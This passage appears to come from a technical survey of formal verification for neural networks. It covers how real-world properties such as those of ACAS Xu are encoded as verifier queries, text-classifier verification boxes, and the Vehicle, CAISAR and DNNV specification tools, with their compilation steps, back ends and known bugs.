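For ACAS Xu, $e$ is simple arithmetic. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft. CAISAR's tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* gives the property both in real units and in the form the network uses. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the constants for converting between the two in the competition's benchmark.

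| Quantity | Property 1 | Conversion | Network's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | at least 55,947.691 | subtract 19,791.091, divide by 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.6799 |
| Both angles (rad) | any | divide by $2\pi$ | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed (ft/s) | at least 1,145 | subtract 650, divide by 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | at most 60 | subtract 600, divide by 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |
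| Score, clear of conflict | at most 1,500 | subtract 7.5189, divide by 373.9499 | at most 3.9911 |

The two sources agree, apart from rounding. The normalized distance is $(55{,}947.691 - 19{,}791.091)/60{,}261 = 0.6$. MathWorks rounds the output constants to 7.52 and 373.95, which gives a threshold of about 3.99112. CAISAR's code uses longer constants, which give the 3.9911256 in its specification.

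A reader of the query sees only the right-hand column. Alberti (2021), in *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax*, recorded the input conditions as bounds on five constants called `x0` to `x4`, without units. The lower bound of 0.6 on distance represents 92% of the maximum, though a reader could easily take it for 60%. The upper bound of 0.6799 is the end of the network's range, 60,760 feet, so "distant" covers a band less than 5,000 feet wide. The negative numbers in the fourth row represent ordinary forward speeds.

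A bound of 55,947.691 feet is a strange choice for an engineer, so somebody probably chose the round value 0.6 in the network's input space and converted it to feet afterwards. If so, the real-world "requirement" was derived from the query.

Errors are hard to spot in this form too. If someone mistakenly subtracts 600, the intruder's constant, from the aircraft's own speed instead of 650, the lower bound becomes about 0.4955. This is still a valid input, but the query now covers only speeds of at least 1,195 feet per second, one eleventh of the intended range. An unsat verdict would look the same as one for the correct query.

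Small discrepancies of this kind exist. CAISAR's code subtracts 19,791.0 from the distance instead of 19,791.091, which moves the boundary by about an inch. The difference hardly matters for aircraft, but a reader can't tell from the query which constant its author used. According to a draft of the tutorial on Frama-C's code server, the normalised values came from the repository of the verifier Marabou, "hence the diverging values from the specification".

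The query also does not specify which version of the network it is for. MathWorks describes a second version of the ACAS Xu networks that takes feet and radians directly. Both versions have five inputs and five outputs, so VNN-LIB's shape checks cannot distinguish them. Applied to the second version, the normalised query would describe two aircraft about seven inches apart, one of them flying at a negative speed.

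Even the direction of the inequality can change. When MathWorks states Property 1 for its own networks, it requires the score to stay *above* a threshold, presumably because its import step multiplies the last layer by −1 so that the highest score is selected.

### Yes/no inputs

Some real-world quantities are discrete. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0 and 1. The constraint $x = 0 \lor x = 1$ expresses this exactly, but each such "or" makes verification require much more computation. The most common solution is therefore to write $0 \le x \le 1$, which also admits meaningless values such as 0.97.

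A proof over the whole interval is still good, because it includes both real cases. The trouble comes when the proof fails. Take a network that computes

$$f(x) = 2x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

and require an output of at most 0.5. The output is 0 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so the property holds for every input that can occur. At $x = 0.5$ the output is 1, and the verifier correctly returns a counterexample that is half yes and half no. The user can throw it away, but then has no proof, and must run the two cases separately. Each further input of this kind doubles the number of cases.

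Categorical quantities create a larger gap than numerical ones. If a network receives the road surface as three numbers, with a 1 for whichever of dry, wet or icy applies, a box that lets each number range from 0 to 1 also contains a road that is all three at once and a road that is none of them. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because it uses the previous advisory to choose among its 45 networks, not as a network input.

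### Pictures of pedestrians

For an image classifier, Cordeiro and colleagues list resizing and normalisation among the usual steps of $e$. Both are formulas, but they start from an array of pixels, while the requirement concerns a pedestrian on a road. The problem space in the requirement is therefore not the input set of $e$. Writing down lemma 2 would require a formula for which pixel arrays show a pedestrian. Nobody has one, so people use small boxes around photographs as a substitute.

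### Sentences as boxes

The gap has been measured best for text. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied small classifiers that could check messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can always disclose that it is one, and the other recognises medical questions. Their method also produced safeNLP, a benchmark that entered VNN-COMP in 2024 and that Ladner and colleagues still list in 2026.

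Here $e$ is a neural network, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters in the main experiments. The classifier $f$ takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The verifier checks only the classifier. The encoder maps every sentence to a vector, but most vectors correspond to no sentence, and nobody can invert the encoder to find which sentences map into a given region.

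To build a region, the researchers take a question such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generate variants by, for example, dropping a word, repeating one or changing the word order. They embed the original and its variants, and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These values bound a box, which a query can express directly.

The method rotates the data before drawing the boxes, so that the data's main directions line up with the axes. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) need a box of area 4, nearly all of it empty. After a rotation of 45 degrees, they lie along one axis and the box shrinks to a line. For larger boxes around many questions, a further step removes known sentences of the wrong class by moving one side of the box inwards, choosing the side that loses the fewest correct sentences.

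To see how much these boxes contain, the researchers generated new variants of the same questions. For questions about robots, a verifier proved 88.67% of the cubes extending 0.005 in each direction around each question, but these cubes contained only 1.95% of the 144,500 new variants. Boxes built from word changes contained 47.67%. For medical questions, boxes built from the output of a rewriting program contained 28.74% of 11,209 variants.

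These larger boxes are harder to prove. Marabou proved 11.69% of the word-change boxes for an ordinarily trained classifier and 45.12% after training on the boxes. For the medical data, it proved 61.57% and 82.24%. The coverage figures count both proved and unproved boxes, so if some new variants fall only in unproved boxes, the share of new variants covered by a proof is lower than 47.67%. The variants are also new typos and rewordings of questions the researchers already had, so a question that a real user phrases from scratch may well be less likely to land in a box.

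A further experiment, which added rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna, also measured how many sentences with the wrong meaning fell inside the boxes. In the worst result, 3 of 3,400 boxes contained such sentences. These boxes held 101 of 40,270 variants of sentences from the other class, including "You a chump". The medical boxes contained none.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the count covers only boxes that the verifier proved, which were 21.89% of the 3,400 in that run. The rate is therefore about 0.4% among proved boxes, compared with 0.09% among all boxes.

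The count also misses mistakes in the variants used to build the boxes. Vicuna rephrased a message asking whether the chatbot was human as a question about enjoying conversation, which no longer asks for disclosure. Two people checked a sample of 50 of its rephrasings of the robot questions and judged that 20% and 24%, respectively, no longer belonged to the original class. Such a rephrasing still lies inside its box, because the box is built to contain it. The researchers filtered out variants whose vectors pointed in too different a direction from the original's, but this relies on the encoder to detect changes of meaning, and the encoder's reliability is also in doubt. The two checkers often disagreed, so the correct class is uncertain for some sentences.

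### Where should the conversion go?

Daggitt and colleagues want the user to write the conversions $e$ and $u$ in the specification and a compiler to work out the query. This is clearly an improvement for ACAS Xu, because the file would give distances in feet and an aviation expert could check it without knowing anything about the network. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, write that other languages cannot in general include such steps, although CAISAR's code for ACAS Xu has functions that convert the numbers back to real units. Someone still has to copy the constants correctly from the training code.

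The approach helps less with the other cases. A specification could express "yes or no" exactly, but the verifier would still have to handle the two values as separate cases. The compiler also has to invert $e$, which is infeasible for a sentence encoder. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to language and vision, which lack clear criteria for correctness.

Another option is to put the preprocessing into the model file and verify it along with the network. The ACAS Xu networks that take feet directly work this way. The preprocessing constants are then stored with the weights, so nobody can pair a network with the wrong constants. However, the file still doesn't record that the unit is feet. A network with a yes/no input could begin by rounding it to 0 or 1. Every value in the interval would then have a meaning, but the verifier would still need to treat the two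 cases separately because the rounded value jumps from 0 to 1. Image resizing is also easy to include in the model file, but it doesn't help specify what a pedestrian looks like.

For text, the model file would have to include the encoder, and Casadio and colleagues put the limit of the best verifiers at tens of millions of parameters. Verifiers have settled some queries about a larger network, VGGNet16, but size may not be the main obstacle. The query would then have to describe a set of sentences. If that set is a finite list, one can run the system on every sentence without a verifier. If it is "every way of asking whether this is a robot", there is no definition to give the verifier.

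The third option is to argue for the link between real-world quantities and network inputs outside the proof. For a yes/no input, the argument takes one line, since 0 and 1 both lie in the interval. For ACAS Xu, it would mean checking the arithmetic by hand, which a compiler can do more reliably. For images and text, this is the only option that addresses meaning, but it gives percentages instead of a theorem. Casadio and colleagues want researchers to publish the share of boxes proved alongside the share of unseen variants that fall inside the boxes and the share of boxes that contain wrong sentences.

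The acceptable amount of error depends on what the boxes are for. If they are meant to hold questions that require the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, a wrong sentence in a proved box makes the chatbot disclose this unnecessarily. If they are meant to hold only harmless messages, a dangerous message in a proved box is treated as verified safe.

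## Vehicle and the compilation of high-level specifications into queries

In Vehicle, users include the conversion from real-world units in the specification, and a compiler generates the query. The compiler can also turn the same specification into a training loss or export it to a theorem prover.

### The language

A Vehicle file is a list of declarations. `@network` introduces a network, `@dataset` introduces data that is too large to write out, `@parameter` introduces a value that the user will supply later, and `@property` marks a statement that the network should satisfy. The rest of the file consists of types and functions. A local robustness specification for a classifier of handwritten digits, with 500 reference images, could look like this:

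```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
classify : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@dataset
trainingImages : Tensor Real [500, 28, 28]

@dataset
trainingLabels : Tensor Label [500]

valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

near : Image -> Image -> Bool
near x centre = forall i j .
  -epsilon <= x ! i ! j - centre ! i ! j <= epsilon

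wins : Image -> Label -> Bool
wins x c = forall d .
  d != c => classify x ! c > classify x ! d

@property
robust : Tensor Bool [500]
robust = foreach k . forall x .
  valid x and near x (trainingImages ! k)
    => wins x (trainingLabels ! k)
```

The specification covers every image whose pixels each lie between 0 and 1 and within epsilon of the corresponding pixel in one of the 500 training images. The network must give each of these images a higher score for the training image's correct label than for any other label.

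The expression `x ! i ! j` is the pixel in row `i` and column `j`, and `=>` means "implies". `foreach` gives 500 separate true-or-false results, so a network can pass for some images and fail for others. The property is slightly stronger than the definition of local robustness in the first section, because it uses the label from the dataset instead of the network's own answer. A network that misclassifies a training image therefore fails at that image, even if it gives the same answer for every nearby image.

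The user supplies the network, images and radius when starting Vehicle, with options such as `--network classify:mnist.onnx` and `--parameter epsilon:0.1`, so the specification file doesn't contain them. To try a radius of 0.05, the user changes one number in the command, whereas a VNN-LIB file would need new bounds for every pixel.

Vehicle's tensor types include sizes, which the compiler checks. In an example from the *Tensors* page of Vehicle's manual, declaring a 2 by 2 matrix but giving it three numbers in each row causes an error. The type `Index 10` covers the numbers 0 to 9, so looking up the score at index 10 is also an error.

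Compiler checks like these would reject two ordinary slips in the car specification from the 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues. The specification declares `currentPosition` but then uses `currentSensor`, and it declares `safeOutput` as a function of the network's outputs but then applies it to the inputs.

The types don't include units, however. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) includes a shorter version of the car specification that leaves out the conversion from metres. If someone used this version with a network trained on rescaled inputs, it would pass every type check but express a different property.

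### Solving for the user's variables

*User variables* are the variables a person writes after `forall` or `exists`, and *network variables* are the inputs and outputs a query declares. A compiler that targets SMT-LIB can keep both kinds and add equations between them. VNN-LIB allows only network variables, so Vehicle must eliminate the user variables.

In their paper on the compiler, Daggitt and colleagues use a network $f$ with two inputs and one output, and ask whether there are numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ such that

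$$a_0 > 0, \quad a_1 > 0, \quad f(a_0 + a_1,\; a_0 - a_1) > 0.$$

The compiler first replaces the use of $f$ with new variables, $x_0$ and $x_1$ for its inputs and $y$ for its output, and records how the inputs arise:

$$x_0 = a_0 + a_1, \qquad x_1 = a_0 - a_1.$$

Adding the two equations gives $2a_0$, and subtracting them gives $2a_1$, so

$$a_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + x_1), \qquad a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 - x_1).$$

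The compiler substitutes these expressions wherever $a_0$ and $a_1$ occur. Below its version line, the query then reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  x real [2])
  (declare-output y real []))

(assert (and (> (* 0.5 (+ x[0] x[1])) 0.0)
             (> (* 0.5 (- x[0] x[1])) 0.0)
             (> y 0.0)))
```

If a verifier finds the solution $x = (3, 1)$, the same formulas give $a = (2, 1)$, so the user sees the answer in the original question's terms.

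Vehicle does the same conversion for the car controller from the previous section, so the user doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The controller's network receives $x_i = (h_i + 4)/8$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the current and previous readings in metres, so $h_i = 8x_i - 4$. Substituting this into the quantity that the property limits, $y + 2h_0 - h_1$, gives $y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 - 4$. Moving the constant 4 to the other side changes the limits from −1.25 and 1.25 to 2.75 and 5.25.

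Sometimes the equations don't determine every variable. If the network's inputs were $a_0 + a_1$ and the constant 0, the compiler could rewrite $a_0$ as $x_0 - a_1$, but $a_1$ would remain, with the conditions $a_1 > 0$ and $x_0 - a_1 > 0$. For such cases Daggitt and colleagues mention Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by pairing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Here $a_1$ must lie between 0 and $x_0$, which is possible exactly when $x_0 > 0$, so that single condition replaces the other two.

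### From "for all" to a tree of queries

The compiler translates a "for all" into a "there exists" with a negated body, and records that it has done so. It negates the body by pushing "not" inwards until it reaches single comparisons. For example, "not ($x \ge 7$ and $y < 3$)" becomes "$x < 7$ or $y \ge 3$".

For the car, the property requires a quantity to stay between two limits, so a value that is too low or too high violates it. Vehicle writes one query for each case because the verifier it uses, Marabou, takes lists of constraints without "or".

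A property can also combine several quantifiers. The manual page Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* includes this example:

```
(forall x . f x ! 0 >= 0.5) and (exists y . f y ! 0 >= 0.75)
```

The first half becomes a query for an input with an output below 0.5, and the second half becomes a query for an input with an output of at least 0.75. The whole property holds if the first query is *unsat* and the second is *sat*. Vehicle stores the queries as a tree whose branches are "and" or "or", marks each negated leaf, and computes the overall result from the verifier's answers. Users therefore don't have to negate anything or interpret "unsat" themselves.

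One property can produce many queries. For the digit classifier, a format without "or" would need 4,500 queries, one for each wrong label of each image, while a VNN-LIB query can list the nine alternatives in one assertion.

Even with VNN-LIB, the compiler has to split a query when the alternatives in a disjunction give different solutions for a user variable. If a specification contains "$v = x$ and …, or $v = x + 2$ and …", no single expression can replace $v$ throughout, so the compiler has to produce a separate query for each alternative.

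### Large tensors and repeated networks

Solving equations one element at a time is slow. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, can take steps proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, that cube is about 480 million.

The compiler can handle most specifications without treating tensor elements individually. In the robustness example, the image `x` enters the network unchanged, so the compiler records one equation between two whole 28 by 28 tensors and makes one substitution. If it finds no equation for a whole tensor, it tries the rows, and then the individual elements. The example with $a_0 + a_1$ and $a_0 - a_1$ requires equations for individual elements because each input mixes two elements.

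A second optimisation removes redundant copies of a network. In the function `wins`, `classify x` appears twice in each of nine comparisons, so a naive translation would declare 18 copies of the classifier. Daggitt and colleagues warn that extra copies can increase a verifier's running time exponentially. After eliminating the user variables, the compiler groups all network inputs that the equations force to be equal and keeps one copy of the network per group.

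The compiler can't identify repeated uses of a network by comparing names, because `f u` and `f v` are the same computation if the specification states elsewhere that `u == v`. In the paper's main example, the compiler has to combine equations about whole tensors, rows and single elements before it can determine that two inputs are the same. It reduces four uses of a network to two.

The resulting query declares the remaining two as `f1` and `f2`, but it omits the `equal-to` line that VNN-LIB 2.0 provides for declaring two networks identical, because the part of VNN-LIB that the paper targets does not include it. Whoever runs the query must therefore supply the same file for both networks, and nothing in the query indicates that the verifier may reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Monotonicity queries thus lose one of the advantages of the new format.

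### How long compilation takes

Daggitt and colleagues timed the compiler on a laptop processor, averaging over ten runs and excluding type-checking. The compiler turned a specification with all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity, they varied the network's input size from 100 to 6,000 numbers, and compilation time grew in proportion to it. No compiler could improve on that rate of growth, because the number of assertions in the query also grows in proportion to the input size.

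They then forced the compiler to work element by element, as an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes). Compiling robustness specifications quickly became impractical, even for fairly small networks. According to the project's release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang*, version 0.2.0, from early 2023, cut the time for a digit robustness specification to 1.5 seconds per image, from "~50 years", which must be an extrapolation.

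The experiment did not test inputs as large as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 25 times as many numbers as the largest input tested. Tensor-level solving would lose its benefit for a specification in which every network input mixes all of the user's variables, though Daggitt and colleagues regard such specifications as rare.

All of these times are for writing the queries. Answering them is a separate and usually much larger task.

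### What the compiler rejects

Vehicle cannot compile a property that nests a "for all" and a "there exists" over infinite sets, for the reasons given in the section on what queries can express. Negation can hide this nesting. For example, the property `forall y . exists x . f x == y` requires every possible output to occur for some input, and `forall y . not (forall x . f x != y)` means the same thing without using `exists`.

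The compiler must also be able to undo any operations applied to a variable before it enters the network. Which operations it can undo depends on its algebraic solver. A solver for linear equations can handle shifts, rescaling and sums, and a stronger one could handle some non-linear steps, but the solution must still be expressible in the query language. If the network receives $a^2$, solving for $a$ gives a square root, which VNN-LIB can't express, so the compiler would have to rewrite the constraints on $a$ some other way.

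The algorithm in the paper accepts non-linear constraints, but according to the manual for version 0.26.1, the released Vehicle software does not allow conditions such as `x * x > 2` in properties for verification. The manual's table of tensor operations lists powers, logarithms and exponentials as unsupported for verification "but easy to add".

Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so a message reporting only that a property is non-linear would be of little help. Suppose a file defines `square v = v * v`. The function is harmless when `v` is `epsilon`, because the user supplies that number before compilation, but it makes the property non-linear when `v` comes from a `forall`. The call may be several functions away from the multiplication.

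Vehicle finds such problems by type-checking the file again, replacing types such as `Real` with labels that record whether each expression is constant, linear or non-linear in the quantified variables. *Compiling higher-order specifications to SMT solvers* (Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. A constant times a linear expression is linear, while the product of two linear expressions is non-linear. Another pass labels expressions by the quantifiers they contain. In this pass, "not" swaps "for all" with "there exists", which exposes the hidden nesting in the example above.

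A type-checker infers labels for function calls, so users don't need to add anything to their files. It also records how it inferred each label, which the compiler can use to show where a variable is introduced and where the specification multiplies it by another variable.

Vehicle does not check whether the verifier supports the layers in the network's ONNX file, and its manual refers users to the verifier's documentation.

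### How far to trust the translation

An "unsat" answer supports the original property only if the compiler has translated it correctly.

In the February 2026 version of the compiler paper, Daggitt and colleagues argue that the compilation is correct but do not prove it formally. Most steps rewrite one part of the formula in place, so each can be checked separately. The exception is the step that records an equation for each use of a network, such as $x_0 = a_0 + a_1$, because it adds the equation elsewhere in the formula. This is safe because $x_0$ is a new variable that nothing else constrains, so the equation cannot exclude any value of $a_0$ or $a_1$. They leave a formal proof, which would have to build on VNN-LIB's network theories, to future work. Such a proof would allow proof certificates for queries to extend to high-level specifications.

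In the 2025 paper, however, Daggitt and colleagues report Agda proofs that compilation to verifier queries and to training losses is sound. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The Agda proofs date from 2024, before VNN-LIB 2.0 existed, so they probably concern a simpler model of the translation. A theorem in the August 2026 paper covers only the export to theorem provers, and it assumes that the type-checker works correctly. In that paper, Daggitt and colleagues accept that the user also has to trust the compiler, but they consider the risk low because the language is small.

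The compiler that people run is a Haskell program, and its past bugs are a reason for some caution. The release notes for version 0.2.0 report a fix for properties that the compiler had wrongly negated. Version 0.4.1 fixed a bug in the evaluation of "or", according to a copy of the changelog from Safety CLI, a service that tracks Python packages. A later entry in the same changelog describes a bug that produced incorrect equations when user variables with a coefficient other than 1 were expressed in terms of network inputs. The car's $h_0 = 8x_0 - 4$ is such a variable, and so is almost any rescaled quantity, so this bug affected the feature that most distinguishes using Vehicle from writing queries by hand. The developers fixed all three bugs years ago, but each could have produced a wrong verdict without any error message.

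Rounding is a further difficulty. Daggitt and colleagues point out that only the algebraic solver does arithmetic, so the algorithm is sound for floating-point numbers if the solver is. A solver that uses ordinary algebra is not sound for them, because it ignores rounding. With 32-bit numbers, $a_0 = 10^8$ and $a_1 = 1$ give $x_0 = x_1 = 10^8$, because both the sum and the difference round to $10^8$. The formula for $a_1$ then returns 0 instead of 1, and the query excludes a case that satisfies the user's condition $a_1 > 0$. A sound solver would have to avoid this rearrangement or widen the condition. Vehicle avoids the issue by assuming real numbers, with the consequences described in the section on ONNX.

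### The current release

Vehicle's latest manual is for version 0.26.1. The documentation for version 0.25.1 dates from June 2026, and new versions have come out every few months.

The compiler can write queries in Marabou's own format or in VNN-LIB. The manual does not specify which version of VNN-LIB, though the compiler paper targets 2.0. Daggitt (2026) links, in slides for a talk, to VNN-LIB output for the car and digit specifications in Vehicle's test suite.

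The `verify` command, however, works only with Marabou. To use another verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, a user must generate the VNN-LIB files, run the verifier on each one, and work out from the tree what the results mean for the original property. The user could again misread "unsat" in that last step.

With Marabou, Vehicle caches the queries and results, together with hashes (short fingerprints) of the network, the datasets and the specification. A `validate` command recomputes the hashes, so a team can detect, without repeating hours of verification, that someone has retrained the network. The check also fails if someone moves or renames a file. It doesn't protect against changes during verification, when Vehicle repeatedly reloads the network from disk and does not detect changes to the file between loads.

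## CAISAR, DNNV and platforms that serve many verifiers

Vehicle's `verify` command runs only Marabou, so anyone who prefers another verifier has to do part of the work by hand. A *prover-agnostic platform* takes one specification, translates it for any of several programs, called its *back ends*, and reports their results in a common form.

The choice of back end affects results a good deal, in ways few users could predict. *The CAISAR Platform* reports a test of three verifiers on the ten ACAS Xu properties, with one network per property and a time limit of a few minutes. nnenum settled all ten properties, Marabou seven and PyRAT six. Marabou crashed on Property 1, which nnenum and PyRAT both proved within ten seconds. Only nnenum settled Property 7, finding a counterexample after about two minutes.

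### DNNV

DNNV, a platform released in 2021, supports thirteen verifiers. Its property language, DNNP, is a set of Python functions, such as `Forall`, `Implies` and `argmax`. A DNNP file can import any Python package, including the code that prepared the training data. In an example by Shriver and colleagues, a classifier of clothing images takes pixel values that the training code has normalized by subtracting 0.2860 and dividing by 0.3530. The user gives a radius of 0.1 in unnormalized pixel values, and Python converts it to 0.283 before DNNV processes the property.

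DNNV then converts the problem into a form that the chosen verifier accepts, for example by simplifying the network. Suppose a layer computes $2x + 1$, and a normalisation layer that the verifier doesn't support then subtracts 3 and divides by 4. DNNV can replace both with a single layer that computes $0.5x - 0.5$. The two versions agree in exact arithmetic but may round differently.

The other kind of change, *property reduction*, deals with verifiers that accept only one type of property. MIPVerify, for example, checks only local robustness. Shriver and colleagues take the property that if the network classifies an image as a coat, the score for "pullover" is not below the score for "sneaker". DNNV adds a few layers to the end of the network that sort its outputs into "violation" and "no violation". Such layers could compute

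$$v = \sum_j \text{ReLU}(y_j - y_{\text{coat}}) + \text{ReLU}(y_{\text{pullover}} - y_{\text{sneaker}})$$

and return the two scores $v$ and 0. The sum is zero only if no class beats "coat" and "sneaker" scores at least as high as "pullover". Otherwise $v$ is positive and the first score wins. The original property has become the question of whether the extended network always picks its first class, which is a robustness property. (This version counts a tie between pullover and sneaker as a violation.)

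Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks and counted the pairs of verifier and benchmark that could run. A pair counted if the verifier could read the problems, whether or not it could solve them. Of the 223 pairs they considered possible, 68 could run without DNNV and 166 with it. nnenum went from one benchmark to thirteen. The code for all thirteen back ends took only about 2,000 lines.

### A specification in CAISAR

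CEA List, a French research institute, released the first version of CAISAR in July 2022. In *CAISAR*, Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) aimed to spare users from having to choose a verifier. They built the platform on Why3, the program-proving system that SONNX also uses. CAISAR uses Why3's specification language, WhyML, and adds types for vectors, datasets and models.

The three-class classifier from the section on VNN-LIB 1.0 computes the scores $2X_0$, $3X_1$ and 0.5. A robustness specification for it, without the lines that import CAISAR's libraries, could look like this:

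```
predicate inside (p: vector t) =
  forall k: int. 0 <= k < length p ->
    (0.0:t) .<= p[k] .<= (1.0:t)

predicate near (p: vector t) (centre: vector t) (eps: t) =
  let d = p - centre in
  forall k: int. 0 <= k < length d ->
    .- eps .<= d[k] .<= eps

predicate wins (m: model) (p: vector t) (c: int) =
  forall j: int. 0 <= j <= 2 -> j <> c ->
    (m @@ p)[c] .> (m @@ p)[j]

predicate robust_at (m: model) (eps: t) (c: int)
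                    (centre: vector t) =
  forall p: vector t. has_length p 2 ->
    inside p -> near p centre eps -> wins m p c

goal robustness:
  let m = Model.read_model "toy.onnx" in
  let data = Dataset.read_dataset "points.csv" in
  CSV.forall_ data (robust_at m (0.125:t))
```

`t` is the type of 64-bit floating-point numbers, `->` means "implies", and `m @@ p` is the output of model `m` for input `p`. Each predicate is a named condition with typed arguments, so passing a label where `near` expects a vector causes an error. The length of a vector is a separate condition (`has_length p 2`), which Cordeiro and colleagues count as a weakness. In Vehicle it would be part of the vector's type.

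### From one file to two verifiers

CAISAR first *interprets* the specification, which means that it evaluates everything it can. It opens the ONNX file and the dataset, in which each line gives a label followed by the input values. If the only line is `0,0.5,0.2`, the condition on the whole dataset becomes a condition on one point. CAISAR then replaces the vector `p` with two separate numbers and writes out each "for all" over positions and labels. Apart from the range from 0 to 1, which is redundant here, this leaves

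$$0.375 \le x_0 \le 0.625 \;\wedge\; 0.075 \le x_1 \le 0.325 \;\Rightarrow\; y_0 > y_1 \wedge y_0 > y_2$$

for all $x_0$ and $x_1$. Interpretation works only if CAISAR can determine the length of every vector.

For nnenum, CAISAR writes a VNN-LIB file with the two input ranges and the negated conclusion, $y_1 \ge y_0$ or $y_2 \ge y_0$. Marabou takes constraints joined by "and", so the same goal needs one query for each alternative. The first query is satisfiable, because at the corner (0.375, 0.325) the scores are 0.75, 0.975 and 0.5. The second is unsatisfiable, because $y_0$ never falls below 0.75. One violation is enough, so the verdict is "Invalid" with either verifier. CAISAR uses "Valid" and "Invalid" to describe the property itself, so the user doesn't have to work out what "unsat" means.

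CAISAR users switch verifiers with the `--prover` option, but good performance may also require extra configuration. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), which accompanies the experiments in *The CAISAR Platform*, uses a special configuration for PyRAT on ACAS Xu, and a different one when the inputs are in feet and radians.

CAISAR's tutorial on handwritten digits, *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset*, has a similar specification for 100 images. In an older revision, nnenum returns "Invalid", and the text describes the network as not robust to a 1% perturbation. But the specification sets the radius to 0.375 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is a 37.5% perturbation, so the failure is hardly surprising. According to the tutorial, CAISAR also could not identify which images had failed. Vehicle's `foreach`, by contrast, gives a separate result for each image.

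### The back ends

*The CAISAR Platform* lists nine back ends, which do rather different jobs:

| Kind | Programs | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network verifiers | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum | A query and a model file |
| Verifier for support vector machines | SAVer | A robustness query and a model file |
| SMT solvers | Alt-Ergo, cvc5, Z3 | One file of formulas that includes the network |
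| Testing tool | AIMOS | A transformation of the inputs and its expected effect |

A *support vector machine* is an older kind of classifier that compares an input with selected training examples. CAISAR can also translate one into a network graph that a neural network verifier can check. On ten digit images, PyRAT gave the same answers as SAVer but took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 350 to 550 times as long. Translation may still be useful, since SAVer only checks robustness and its development seems to have stopped.

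AIMOS only runs tests. Girard-Satabin and colleagues used it to check whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks swap left and right in their advice when an encounter is mirrored. The networks gave the expected answer in 89.7% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the advisory. Even a high percentage is not a proof, which matters when a user compares answers from AIMOS and PyRAT.

According to the changelog in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), version 4.0 added support for networks with low-precision numbers, and version 5.0, from December 2025, added global robustness. Version 5.0 also has an option to trade precision against speed for every back end. The package page now lists version 6.0. To add a back end, a developer writes a description of the theories it supports, a configuration entry and, if necessary, a *printer* that produces the back end's input format.

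CAISAR can run several tools on the same goal and summarise which succeeded. Its developers also aimed in 2022 to have it choose a verifier automatically. In 2025 they were still working on rules that would suggest one based on past successes with similar properties and networks.

### When verifiers disagree

In the ACAS Xu experiments, Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all proved Property 10 on the chosen network, but maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou, returned a counterexample. Maraboupy had also issued warnings about numerical accuracy. The researchers suspect that a precision mismatch caused the contradiction, because CAISAR writes its specifications with 64-bit numbers and the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit ones.

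The user should settle such a case by checking the proposed counterexample on the original network, as DNNV does automatically, rather than by a three-to-one majority. If the violation is real, the property fails, at least for the network as it runs, however many verifiers reported a proof. If the violation is no larger than a rounding error, the conflict may come only from the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. If there is no violation, the user can discard the counterexample, but this doesn't make the proofs any stronger.

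Agreement between back ends is some evidence that a result is correct, since they use different algorithms, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because CAISAR generates all their queries. If a bug in the interpretation step dropped a constraint, every verifier could correctly check the same wrong property. Specifying the property again in Vehicle and comparing the results would take more work but would be a more independent check.

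### Moving part of the property into the network

Many verifiers accept a fairly wide range of ONNX operators but only simple constraints. CAISAR takes advantage of this by turning arithmetic in the specification into extra nodes in the network. *The CAISAR Platform* gives an example with two networks, $n_1$ with one input and $n_2$ with two:

$$n_2\big(n_1(x_1),\; x_1 + \varepsilon\big) + n_1(x_0) > 0.$$

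CAISAR generates a network $n_3$ with inputs $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\varepsilon$. One node adds $x_1$ and $\varepsilon$, a copy of $n_1$ processes $x_1$, and another node joins the two results into a vector for $n_2$. A second copy of $n_1$ processes $x_0$, and a last node adds its output to that of $n_2$. For example, if $n_1(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $n_2(a, b) = a - b$, the inputs (1, 2, 0.5) give $(2 - 2.5) + 1 = 0.5$. The verifier receives only $n_3$, ranges for its inputs, and the condition that its output is positive.

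The same method lets users state ACAS Xu's properties in feet. CAISAR adds nodes before the network that normalise each input by subtraction and division, and nodes after it that reverse the conversion. Verifiers perform much worse with these nodes, which handle one number at a time, because they are fastest on whole tensors. PyRAT settled two ACAS Xu properties, down from six. nnenum crashed on three of the ten. Marabou failed on all of them because it did not support the operator that joins values into a vector, and maraboupy reported counterexamples to Properties 4, 5 and 9, which it had proved in the normalised form.

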